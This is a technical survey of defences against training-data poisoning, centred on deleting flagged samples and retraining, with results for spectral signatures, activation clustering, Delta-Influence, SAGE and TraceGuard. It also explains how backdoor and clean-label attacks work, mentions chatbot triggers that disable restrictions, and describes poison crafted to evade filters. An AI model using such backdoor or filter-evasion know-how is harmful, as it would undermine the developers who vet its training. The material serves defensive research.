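# Removing flagged samples and retraining as a defence against data poisoning

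## The procedure and the attacks it answers

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from its training data. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or alters training samples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. When a developer discovers such an attack, the most direct repair is to delete the samples that look malicious and retrain the model on the rest. If the attack still works, the developer deletes more samples and retrains again.

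Attackers can poison training data because developers rarely produce all of it themselves. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes one cheap method in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a domain on the list and replace its content. NIST also records attacks outside the laboratory on two systems that kept learning from incoming data after their release. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam classifier, and somebody submitted slightly varied ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files, so that classifiers would mislabel that ransomware family.

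### Kinds of poisoning

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sort poisoning attacks by their effect on the finished model, using the example of a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible on ordinary inputs, so that the model mistakes stop signs in general for speed-limit signs. NIST calls this availability poisoning because the aim is to make the model useless. In targeted poisoning, the attacker makes the model mislabel one or a few chosen inputs, called targets, such as a photograph of the stop sign at one junction, while it classifies other signs correctly. The attacker does not alter the targets. In backdoor poisoning, the error appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, the model labels a stop sign as a speed-limit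 sign only when the sign has a small sticker on it.

BadNets, the first backdoor attack, dates from 2017. The attacker stamps a trigger on some training images and relabels them as a chosen class, and the model learns to treat the trigger as evidence for that class. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, reproduced the attack by turning 0.3% of the pixels white at the bottom right of an image and relabelling every stamped image as class zero. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, this patch covers about three pixels. In their main experiments they poisoned 1% of the training images this way.

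Text data can be poisoned in much the same way. NIST describes an early attack on spam filters in which the attackers wrote spam emails for the training data that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on them learns to treat those words as evidence of spam and blocks legitimate messages, which makes this an indiscriminate attack. To create a text backdoor, an attacker might add one unusual word to some negative film reviews and label them positive, so that the trained model classifies any negative review containing the word as positive. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists single tokens, whole sentences and writing styles among the triggers in use. With a chatbot, there may be no label to change, and the trigger phrase can instead switch off the restrictions on what the model will produce.

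Poisoning attacks also differ in whether they change labels. Take a clean sample $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ its correct label. The attacker replaces it with $(x + \delta,\, y')$, where $\delta$ is a change to the input. The poison is dirty-label if $y' \neq y$ and clean-label if $y' = y$. BadNets is dirty-label, and so is label flipping, which changes only the label ($\delta = 0$). Clean-label attacks suit an attacker who can contribute samples but does not control their labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the label. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than dirty-label ones.

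It is less obvious how a correctly labelled picture can do harm. One method, feature collision, works on the network's internal representation of an image, written $\phi$. The attacker takes a speed-limit sign $x$ and a target stop sign $z$, and looks for a small $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(z) \rVert_2^2 .$$

The altered image still looks like a speed-limit sign and its label matches, so a person checking the data finds nothing wrong. But the last layer of the classifier uses only the output of $\phi$. Training therefore attaches the label "speed limit" to the region around $\phi(z)$, which includes the target stop sign. Cinà and colleagues note that the attack fails if training also updates $\phi$, so it applies to fine-tuning, where a developer trains only the final part of a ready-made network on new data. Later clean-label attacks also work when the victim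 trains the whole network from scratch.

The defender deletes dirty-label and clean-label poison in the same way but has to find them differently. A mismatch between an image and its label can expose dirty-label poison. Clean-label poison has labels that match its images, so the defender needs some other suspicious sign to find it.

### The loop

Write $D$ for the training set, $P$ for the poisoned samples in it, and $F$ for the flagged set, meaning the samples that a detector or investigator marks for deletion. The defender has $D$ and $F$ but does not know $P$. Let $A$ stand for the training recipe: the architecture, the starting parameters, the optimiser and its settings. Then $A(D)$ is the original poisoned model and $A(D \setminus F)$ is the model trained on $D$ without $F$. One round runs as follows:

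1. Give every remaining sample a suspicion score, and add to $F$ those whose score exceeds a cut-off $c$.
2. Delete them, which leaves $D \setminus F$.
3. Train $A(D \setminus F)$.
4. Test this model for the attack and for ordinary accuracy. If the stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance, holds, stop; otherwise go back to step 1.

$F$ contains every sample the defender has deleted so far, and $F_t$ is the batch deleted in round $t$.

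The defender needs the training data to run this procedure, so anyone who has only downloaded a finished model cannot use it. The defender also needs the training recipe, control over the training and the money to train again. Cinà and colleagues describe customers who outsource training to a third party that may itself be the attacker. Such a customer can delete samples from the dataset but cannot be sure that the trainer uses the cleaned version.

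Any scoring method relies on an assumption about what poisoned samples look like, whether or not its designers state it. The usual rationale for scoring, as Cinà and colleagues put it, is that poisoned samples must differ from the rest or they would have no effect on training. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how they differ. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data unless one assumes something about the attack.

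Finally, the defender needs a way to test for the attack. Experimenters already have one, because they planted the trigger or chose the target, but a working developer may have only a report of strange behaviour. Ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal indiscriminate poisoning. To test for a backdoor, the developer must have the trigger or reconstruct it, and to test for targeted poisoning, they must know which input the attacker cared about. A developer who can score samples but cannot test for the attack can still delete the flagged samples and retrain, but won't know whether it worked.

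### Four measures

Recall and precision describe the deletion. Recall is the share of poisoned samples $P$ that are in the flagged set $F$, or $|F \cap P| / |P|$; some papers call it the true positive rate. Precision is the share of the flagged set that is poisoned, or $|F \cap P| / |F|$.

Suppose the training set has ten images. Images 1 to 3 are stop signs with a white square and the false label "speed limit", and images 4 to 10 are clean. A detector flags images 1, 2, 4 and 5. It finds two of the three poisoned images, so recall is 67%, and two of its four flags are correct, so precision is 50%. Removing the flagged images leaves six, one of them poisoned. The poisoned share drops from 30% to about 17%, but the removal also discards two clean images.

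The other two measures describe how the retrained model performs on test inputs not used in training. The attack success rate (ASR), which some papers call the poison success rate, is the share of triggered or targeted test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's intended output. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test inputs, which are neither triggered nor targeted. If the retrained sign classifier labels four out of ten stop signs with white squares as "speed limit" and classifies nine out of ten ordinary signs correctly, its ASR is 40% and its clean accuracy is 90%.

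The ASR should exclude test images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, because the model is right to put them there. With a single target, one trained model has an ASR of either 0% or 100%, so an intermediate figure is meaningful only as an average over many targets or training runs. Goel and colleagues report accuracy on the triggered inputs instead of ASR. With more than two classes, the two figures need not add up to 100%, because a model can stop giving the attacker's answer and still give a wrong one. Indiscriminate poisoning has no trigger or target, so the damage shows up in clean accuracy.

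Goel and colleagues also use a quantity $\alpha$, the fraction of the manipulated samples that the developer has identified. This is the same as recall. They assume that every identified sample is manipulated (100% precision), which real detectors seldom guarantee.

### Why it serves as a baseline

If $F$ contains every sample in $P$, and training starts from parameters that $P$ never influenced, then no poisoned sample is used to compute $A(D \setminus F)$. The defender therefore does not need to know how the attack works, find the trigger or locate the damage inside the network.

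When $F$ is exactly $P$, the procedure becomes oracle retraining, which only an experimenter who knows all the poison can carry out. Goel and colleagues treat $A(D \setminus P)$ as the best outcome available and measure other repairs by how close they come to it. *MUBox* (2025) uses the same reference in its framework for evaluating machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that chosen samples lose their influence, usually without full retraining. In one test, the experimenters took 500 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and swapped their labels between pairs of classes (0 with 9, 1 with 8 and so on). They assumed that the model's owner had identified all 5,000 images, and plotted each unlearning method between a line for the poisoned model and a line for the model retrained without the poison.

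Even oracle retraining need not bring the ASR to zero, because a clean classifier still makes mistakes and will sometimes predict the attacker's target class by chance. If a ten-class model misclassifies 5% of triggered images and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, its ASR is about 0.6%. The fair target for a defence is therefore the oracle model's ASR.

The argument depends on two conditions, the first of which is that every poisoned sample is deleted (100% recall). This does not require high precision, though low precision means losing clean data. Deleting clean samples can also leave a trace of the attack, since the poison may have influenced which ones the detector flagged. *Potion* (2024) points out that retraining can bring the trigger back when some poison remains, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) therefore does not consider such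 a model a gold standard.

The other condition is that retraining must start from parameters the poison has not affected. NIST counts retraining "from scratch or from a certain checkpoint" as exact unlearning, where a checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved during training. To remove the effects of poisoning, the checkpoint must date from before the model was trained on any poisoned data. A network downloaded from elsewhere can also fail this condition. NIST notes that researchers have found backdoors in pre-trained models that persist through a user's own fine-tuning, and deleting samples from the fine-tuning data cannot remove a backdoor that was already there.

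The idea that retraining is the ideal comes from privacy law, where there is rarely doubt about what to delete, because a person's request to a company specifies the records. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces machine unlearning to work by Cao and Yang in 2015 and describes its aim as a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without the chosen data. Goel and colleagues observe that the difficulty in that setting is computational, since the right result is known and the problem is to reach it with less computation. With poisoning, the developer isn't given a list of what to delete and has to infer $P$ from a sample of it or from a detector's scores, which adds a statistical problem to the computational one.

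The procedure is also a practical baseline because it requires only $F$ from the detector and a model that can be retrained. It therefore works with any detector and any architecture, including methods that appear after an experiment was designed. An experimenter can also use the same $F$ in another repair method and compare the results.

### Origins

Filtering of training data is about as old as the attacks. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. The first defences followed in 2008 and 2009, according to the timeline of Cinà and colleagues, and also came from computer security. Cretu and colleagues trained several models on different subsets of network traffic and used their votes to decide which data to discard. Nelson and colleagues proposed RONI, which tests the effect of adding each sample to the training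 set and excludes the sample if accuracy falls. Like the later procedure, RONI judges a sample by how training on it affects the model.

Targeted and backdoor poisoning attacks appeared in 2017. They were designed to leave overall accuracy intact, so checking it did little to detect them. Defenders of neural networks instead looked for training samples whose internal representations were outliers or formed a separate cluster. They generally have to train a network on the suspect data to get those representations, so one round of the loop consists of training, scoring the samples, deleting those flagged and retraining.

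Deletion is still widely used, though it now has alternatives. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists it beside methods that remove the trigger from suspicious images so that they can be kept as useful data, and methods that alter the training process so that leftover poison has less effect. According to *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), most approaches to training a clean model on poisoned data try to separate out the benign data and learn from it. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) presents one example, HARVEY, which trains a reference model to learn the suspected poison and unlearn the rest, refines the split over several iterations, and then removes the poisoned samples. The paper reports a worst-case attack success rate below 2% across the attacks tested, with clean accuracy preserved.

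"Remove and retrain" is also the name of an unrelated test, ROAR, which evaluates methods that rank input features, such as pixels, by importance. The test deletes features, retrains the model, and measures the drop in accuracy.

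## Choosing which samples to delete and how many

Step 1 of each round leaves open how to score the samples and where to set the cut-off. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, both from 2018, search each class for a group of samples that the network treats differently from the rest. Delta-Influence, from 2024, traces one wrong output of the trained model back to the training samples responsible for it.

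### Spectral signatures

A network trained on backdoored data learns to amplify the trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this side effect to find the poison. In the network's internal features $\phi(x)$, the poisoned images of a class sit apart from the clean ones, all in roughly the same direction. The method looks for that direction:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect training set.
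2. Take one class with $n$ samples, compute the features $\phi(x_i)$ of each, and subtract the class average $\bar\phi$.
3. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix $M$ and compute its singular value decomposition. The top right singular vector $v$ is the direction in which the features of this class vary most.
4. Give each sample the score $s_i = \big((\phi(x_i) - \bar\phi)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Delete the $1.5k$ samples with the highest scores, where $k$ is an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples. Do the same for every class, then retrain from random parameters.

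The covariance of the features explains why $v$ should point towards the poison. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned fraction of the class and $d$ the difference between the average features of its clean and poisoned samples. Then

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,d\,d^{\top}.$$

The last term adds variance only along $d$. If it is large compared with the ordinary spread of the features, $v$ points nearly along $d$ and the poisoned samples get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups separate when $\lVert d\rVert^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of either group in any direction. This guarantee requires the averages to lie about 11$\sigma$ apart at 5% poison and about 24$\sigma$ apart at 1%. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, as they acknowledge,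 but the dependence on $\varepsilon$ matters in practice because rarer poison has to differ more from the clean samples to be separated.

Each CIFAR-10 class had 5,000 images. The experimenters stamped a single pixel, an X or an L on 250 or 500 images from another class and added them to the target class. In nine of the 16 runs in the main results, one pass of deletion removed all the poisoned images. In the worst run, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93% throughout. The same calculation on raw pixels failed because ordinary variation between photographs obscured the trigger.

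The defender needs to know the bound $k$, and even when $k is exactly right, the method deletes many clean images. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the algorithm deletes from all ten. With $k = 250$, it deletes 375 images per class, or 3,750 in total, so precision cannot exceed 6.7%. CIFAR-10 has enough images per class that this loss doesn't noticeably reduce accuracy.

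The problem is more serious when the poison doesn't separate from the clean data in the features at all. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on target classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, assuming the defender knew which class to search. At a cut-off that should flag 135 images, the method found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and about half of them for one pair. A random choice of 135 images would have caught about 17. So for most pairs, the poisoned images scored lower than many clean ones, and loosening the cut-off a little would mainly have deleted more clean images.

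*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models trained on source code rather than images. The attacks it tested reached an attack success rate of 100% with as little as 1% of the training data poisoned.

### Activation clustering

A network may label a clean speed-limit sign "speed limit" because it detects the features of speed-limit signs, but give a poisoned stop sign the same label because it detects stop-sign features together with a sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that this difference should be visible in the network's activations, the numbers that its last hidden layer produces for each sample.

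Their method also begins by training on the suspect data. It then takes one class at a time and reduces each sample's activations to a short vector $a_i$ of ten numbers with independent component analysis, which separates a signal into statistically independent parts. Finally it divides the class into two clusters $C_1$ and $C_2$ with $k$-means, which looks for the split that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\ \sum_{i \in C_k} \lVert a_i - m_k \rVert^2 ,$$

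where $m_k$ is the average of cluster $k$. The algorithm returns two clusters for any class, poisoned or clean, so the defender still has to decide whether to delete one of them. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- **Relative size.** With 15% poison, the classes usually split 85 to 15. Clean classes split more evenly, 70 to 30 at worst. A defender who believes that at most $p$% of a class is poisoned can delete any cluster smaller than that.
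- **Silhouette score.** This standard measure is high when two clusters describe the data well. Most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15 and no clean class scored above 0.11, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09, so no threshold separates the groups perfectly.
- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the samples left out. Let $l$ be the number that receive their original label and $q$ the number that receive the most common other label. If $l/q < 1$, the cluster is probably poison.

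The third test is itself a small round of removal and retraining. A model trained without the poisoned stop signs classifies them as stop signs, despite their labels. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. Chen and colleagues consider this the best automatic test, though it requires an extra training run.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with nearly 100% accuracy when 10% of the data was poison. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate. In the paper's early test on text, the experimenters added an invented signature word to the end of some positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The class of negative reviews then split into clusters of 4,798 and 479, and the smaller cluster contained the poison. Its most prominent words included "good", "fun" and the signature, so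 a person could confirm the finding by reading a few reviews. Deleting the smaller cluster would remove about 9% of the class, nearly all of it poison.

These conditions were favourable because poison made up roughly a tenth to a third of the target class and the trigger was distinctive. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), subtler triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, do not produce well-separated clusters. In their tests, Tran and colleagues mostly removed the samples poisoned with single-pixel triggers, which suggests that a shift along one direction can be detectable even where the groups overlap too much for $k$-means to separate them.

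### Tracing back from a wrong output

Both methods search every class without knowing what the attack does. But a report of strange behaviour gives the developer an input on which the model went wrong. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses one such input to find the poisoned samples.

They build on influence functions, which estimate how much each training sample contributed to a particular output. Take a training sample $z_i$ and an affected test input $z$, paired with the label that the poisoned model gives it. The influence of $z_i$ on that output is

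$$I(z_i, z) = \nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\nabla$ its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A positive value means that training on $z_i$ made the output more likely. (The paper prints the formula with a minus sign, but the changes it reports fit the sign used here.) $H$ is far too large to compute for a neural network, so the method uses an approximation called EK-FAC.

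The obvious approach is to delete the samples with the highest influence. Li, Li and colleagues found it unreliable, and they look at how influence changes instead. They give the test input a random new label and alter the picture by flipping, rotating, blurring or recolouring it. If $g_j$ is the $j$-th such transformation, the change is

$$\Delta I_{ij} = I\big(z_i,\, g_j(z)\big) - I(z_i, z).$$

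Poisoned samples tie the trigger to the attacker's label, so their influence drops sharply when the label changes, while the influence of clean samples changes little or in no consistent direction. Any one transformation still lowers the influence of some clean samples. The method therefore applies $n_b$ transformations and flags sample $i$ only if its change in influence under transformation $j$, $\Delta I_{ij}$, is below a threshold $\tau$ for at least $n_b - n_{\text{tol}}$ of them, where $n_{\text{tol}}$ is the number of exceptions allowed. Setting $n_{\text{tol}}$ to 1 worked in most cases.

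In a test on CIFAR-10, relabelling improved recall and altering the picture improved precision. The test used a frequency trigger, which is a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Relabelling alone gave 100% recall at 6.3% precision. Altering only the picture raised precision to 28.9% but found just 26.4% of the poison. Doing both kept recall at 100% and gave 13.3% precision.

The defender needs the training data, the trained model and one affected test input, but no trusted data or estimate of the amount of poison. Starting from a known poisoned training image instead of the test input can fail. In CIFAR-10 experiments with Witches' Brew, a clean-label targeted attack, doing so gave a recall of 8.4%, and the attack still succeeded every time after retraining. Starting from the misclassified test image removed the attack. The method searches only for the poison behind the reported output,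 so it would presumably miss a second, unrelated backdoor in the same data.

### Where to put the cut-off

Lowering the cut-off adds samples to the flagged set and never takes any out, so recall can only rise. Precision usually falls, because the samples further down the ranking are more often clean. With a strict cut-off some poison stays in the data, and with a loose one the defender pays in clean samples. The number of deletions follows from the two measures:

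$$|F| = \frac{\text{recall} \times |P|}{\text{precision}} .$$

Deleting a fixed share of the data, such as the top 5%, can remove too many samples or too few. If 1% of the data is poisoned, at least 80% of the deleted samples are clean, however good the ranking is. If 20% is poisoned, the defender removes at most a quarter of the poisoned samples. Spectral signatures avoid this only by requiring the bound $k$, which the defender must guess instead. The relative-size test for clusters needs a similar guess.

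Li, Li and colleagues tuned the cut-off for the methods they compared by searching a grid of values and judging the results on a small validation set. For Delta-Influence, they tried $\tau$ at 0, −1, −5, −10 and −100. They report that spectral signatures were sensitive to both of their settings, while activation clustering worked with the same setting throughout. Developers have no list of known poison on which to measure recall, so published detection figures may overstate how well methods would work in practice if their results depend heavily on the threshold.

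### Deletions in a direct comparison

The comparison covered BadNets, Witches' Brew and the frequency trigger, which is dirty-label, on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. The experimenters poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100, they poisoned 350 images for BadNets and 125 for each of the other two attacks. Besides the three detection methods above, they tested a detector that checks an image's frequencies for traces of triggers, and two plain influence scores, TRAK and EK-FAC. Each table cell gives recall, then precision, averaged over three runs.

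| Method | CIFAR-10, frequency | CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10, BadNets | CIFAR-100, frequency | CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | CIFAR-100, BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 88.3% / 1.3% | 96.8% / 1.4% | 88.3% / 3.6% | 78.4% / 0.5% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 82.6% / 1.3% |
| Activation clustering | 99.1% / 2.2% | 93.4% / 2.1% | 94.9% / 2.2% | 100% / 0.6% | 55.2% / 0.3% | 96.3% / 1.6% |
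| Frequency detector | 3.2% / 0.4% | 93.6% / 10.2% | 72.3% / 8.0% | 2.4% / 0.1% | 78.4% / 1.8% | 85.7% / 5.3% |
| TRAK | 70.6% / 1.4% | 49.8% / 1.0% | 93.6% / 1.9% | 96.8% / 0.5% | 48.0% / 0.2% | 100% / 1.4% |
| EK-FAC | 100% / 2.9% | 17.4% / 0.8% | 67.1% / 2.8% | 96.8% / 0.9% | 47.2% / 0.4% | 70.0% / 3.2% |
| Delta-Influence | 100% / 13.3% | 19.4% / 3.3% | 99.1% / 17.6% | 100% / 2.9% | 62.4% / 2.1% | 96.9% / 37.3% |

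The recall figures look good for most methods, but the precision figures are very low. The frequency trigger on CIFAR-10 shows what this means in images. Delta-Influence found all 500 poisoned images at 13.3% precision, so it flagged 500 / 0.133, or about 3,760. Activation clustering found 99.1% of them, about 495, at 2.2% precision, so it flagged about 22,500. The same calculation for the other methods gives these approximate numbers:

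| Method | Images deleted | Clean images deleted | Share of clean data lost | Poisoned images left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Influence | 3,760 | 3,260 | 7% | 0 |
| EK-FAC | 17,200 | 16,700 | 34% | 0 |
| Activation clustering | 22,500 | 22,000 | 45% | 5 |
| TRAK | 25,200 | 24,900 | 50% | 147 |
| Spectral signatures | 34,000 | 33,500 | 68% | 59 |
| Frequency detector | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8% | 484 |

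Activation clustering deleted nearly seven times as many clean images as Delta-Influence and still missed a few poisoned ones. The total of 22,500 is what one would expect if the defence had deleted the smaller cluster in all ten classes, since clean classes split roughly in half. Chen and colleagues designed their tests to prevent the defence from deleting a cluster in every class.

Deleting images at random would have a precision of about 1% at any cut-off, because 1% of the images are poisoned. Spectral signatures did little better, at 1.3%. A different cut-off would not have helped much, because the method ranked the samples poorly. Its AuROC, the probability that a random poisoned sample is ranked above a random clean one, was 0.53, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The AuROC was 0.77 for activation clustering and 0.96 for Delta-Influence.

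Li, Li and colleagues then retrained from scratch on the samples each method had left, and counted the repair as successful if the ASR fell below 5%. Delta-Influence succeeded in all six cases. Activation clustering and EK-FAC, the next best, succeeded in three each. Activation clustering had recall above 93% in five of the six cases, so in at least two it failed despite deleting more than 93% of the poison. But Delta-Influence removed the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10 after finding only 19.4% of its poison, because a few of the poisoned images caused most of the attack's effect. Recall alone is therefore a poor predictor of the ASR after retraining.

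Precision matters more when data is scarce. Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, has about 9,500 training images, 858 of which carried the BadNets patch. Using one affected test input, EK-FAC and Delta-Influence each found at least 99% of the poison and brought the ASR below 1%. But EK-FAC deleted about 3,850 images, and clean accuracy was 68.7% afterwards, while Delta-Influence deleted about 1,750, and clean accuracy was 79.7%. Using ten affected test inputs instead of one raised Delta-Influence's precision from 49.0% to 67.2% but hardly changed clean accuracy.

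### Poison designed to pass the filter

An attacker who expects a filter can design the poison to evade it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested this with indiscriminate attacks on a linear classifier, using five filters. Two measured how far a sample lies from the average of its class. The other three used its distance from its nearest neighbours, its training loss, and its distance from the main directions of variation in the data. Each filter deleted a fixed share of each class, such as the most extreme 5% of samples.

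Attacks designed to evade these filters got past them, although none of the existing attacks tested did. With 3% poisoned data, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on Enron spam-detection emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. A filter that deletes 5% of the samples deletes enough to remove all of that poison, so failures of this kind come from how the filter ranks samples, not from how many it deletes.

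The paper's lessons apply to any score. Poisoned samples need not look unusual individually if the attacker coordinates them, and they need not have a high loss under the poisoned model. The filters also learn what is normal from the suspect data, including the poison. Spectral signatures and activation clustering share this weakness because both take their features from a network trained on the poisoned set. Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. Their results therefore describe a bad case, but testing a filter only against attacks that weren't designed to evade it does not rule that case out.

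### Trusted data that turns out to be poisoned

Some detectors learn what is normal from trusted samples instead of from the suspect data. They have assumed access to anywhere from 100 to 10,000 images verified as clean. *SAGE*, by Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), summarises findings from *Meta-Sift*, by Zeng and colleagues, on what happens when some of those images are poisoned. The performance of five such defences collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 pushed the frequency detector's performance below random guessing.

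Careful inspection does not reliably prevent this. In the same study, 48 professional annotators examined 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned samples whose images had been altered but whose labels were intact. Zeng and colleagues also tested five criteria for automatically selecting clean CIFAR-10 images. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection under at least one attack.

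Han and colleagues propose a detector, SAGE, that uses known poison as well as known clean data. On CIFAR-10 the defender verifies 22 training images, two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. A network trained beforehand on CIFAR-100 turns each image into a feature vector $h$. For every other training image $i$, SAGE computes a weighted vote of the verified images:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\lambda \cos(h_i, h_j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\lambda \cos(h_i, h_j)}},$$

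where $g_j$ is 1 if verified image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the nearest images dominate. The defender deletes image $i$ if $\hat g_i \ge 0.5$. An image equally similar to all 22 would get 2/22, or about 0.09, so it has to be much closer to the known poison than to the clean examples.

SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in each of three clean-label targeted attacks. It deleted 769 to 995 images in total and reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 5% or less. In one setting of Gradient Matching (also known as Witches' Brew), the defence EPIC also reduced the ASR to 5%, but it deleted about 20,174 images, compared with 897 for SAGE. Only about 60 of the images EPIC deleted were poisoned, whereas deleting the same number at random would have caught about 200. The ASR alone therefore doesn't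 show how accurately a defence identifies poisoned images.

SAGE also lowered clean accuracy in that setting, from 94.9% without any defence to 89.9%, a surprisingly large drop for deleting under 2% of the data. It was weaker against backdoors. Four clean-label backdoor attacks that succeeded on 90% to 94% of triggered images without a defence still succeeded on 13% to 46% after SAGE. Activation clustering did better on one of the four, reducing its success rate to 4%, but left the other three at 89% or more.

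Han and colleagues suggest getting the verified poison from forensic work after an incident, but Li, Li and colleagues argue that with attacks such as Witches' Brew, a developer is more likely to notice a wrong output than to identify a poisoned training image. The annotator results support this argument, at least for poison that looks normal. The clean examples also need to be balanced across the classes. When Han and colleagues did not balance them, SAGE deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 180 to 220.

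### Letting the data set the cut-off

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid guessing the amount of poison. Their method filters datasets of image-text pairs before training. It uses ready-made networks to turn images and text into vectors, and compares each pair with similar pairs. For example, it checks whether samples with similar images also have similar text, how often a phrase recurs across the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase makes the text fit the image's neighbours better. These features yield five rankings by suspicion, and $a_i$ is the number of rankings that place sample $i$ in their top 10%.

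TraceGuard then picks one ranking as a base and considers deleting its top fraction $p$. Let $c_p$ be the average count inside that group minus the average count outside it. The method chooses the $p$ that maximises

$$p\,(c_p - 2)$$

among the fractions for which $c_p$ is at least 1. Suppose that $c_p$ is 4 for the top 5% and 2.3 for the top 20%. The two values are 0.10 and 0.06, so the method selects the top 5%. If the top 20% had also stood out clearly, with $c_p = 3$, its value would be 0.20 and the method would select the larger group. A further step can replace this selection with samples that share an uncommon phrase, or with a smaller group that ends at a sharp drop in the scores.

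Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard deleted on average 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. After retraining on the remaining data, the attack success rate (ASR) was at most 1% in 13 of the 19. The adaptive cut-off accounts for much of this. In a test on five of the attacks, deleting a fixed 5% left the ASR between 59% and 100%, while the full method left it at 3.2% or less. The choice of samples also mattered, since deleting the same number at random left the ASR above 87% against the BadCLIP++ attack.

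An adaptive cut-off still needs features that distinguish poisoned samples from clean ones. TraceGuard missed BadCLIP++ at all four of the tested poison rates below 5%, so it may fail against the small amounts of poison that a careful attacker would prefer. In a test with a text-triggered backdoor, an attacker who knew the method varied the wording, which cut TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 12.7% and raised the attack success rate after filtering from about 1.6% to 16.5%.

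The method also deletes samples from clean data. When no fraction meets the condition on $c_p$, it uses the smallest fraction tested, so its first step always selects some samples. Li, Xiao and colleagues found that it deleted 5% to 10% of the samples in collections without any poison, and 20% when the collection mixed several sources. A developer who is unsure whether an attack took place therefore cannot treat flagged samples as evidence of one.

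## What happens when some poison stays in the data

Detectors usually miss some of the poison, so the defender often retrains on data that still contains some. With a backdoor, deleting 80% of the poisoned samples may leave the attack almost as effective as before.

### Why the attack comes back

Suppose 500 training images of stop signs carry a white square and the false label "speed limit", and the defender deletes 400 of them. The remaining 100 still have the false label, and no clean image pairs the square with a correct label, because the square does not occur in ordinary photographs. The rule "white square means speed limit" therefore fits the reduced dataset as well as it fitted the original, although the network has fewer examples to learn it from.

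A model with a single weight shows why fewer examples may make little difference. Let $w$ be the amount that the trigger adds to the score of the attacker's class, and let $b$ be the lead that the rest of the image gives to the correct class. The model follows the trigger when $w > b$. If there are $n$ poisoned samples and training penalises large weights with strength $\lambda$, then $w$ minimises

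$$n\,\log\!\left(1+e^{\,b-w}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,w^2 .$$

The solution is $w = b$ when $n = 2\lambda b$, and the attack works for any larger $n$. With $b = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the threshold is 10 samples. Deleting 400 of 500 poisoned samples lowers $w$ only from 9.0 to 7.5, still well above 5. Real networks are far more complicated, but they can behave similarly, in that the attack keeps working after repeated deletions and then fails once few enough samples are left.

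Wrong labels without a trigger behave differently. Suppose half of the cats in a dataset carry the label "dog", and the defender deletes a fraction $\alpha$ of those mislabelled cats. The share of the remaining cats with the wrong label is then

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2-\alpha},$$

which falls from 50% to 33% when $\alpha$ is one half and to 17% when it is 80%. The correctly labelled cats contradict the mislabelled ones, so every deletion shifts the balance of the evidence.

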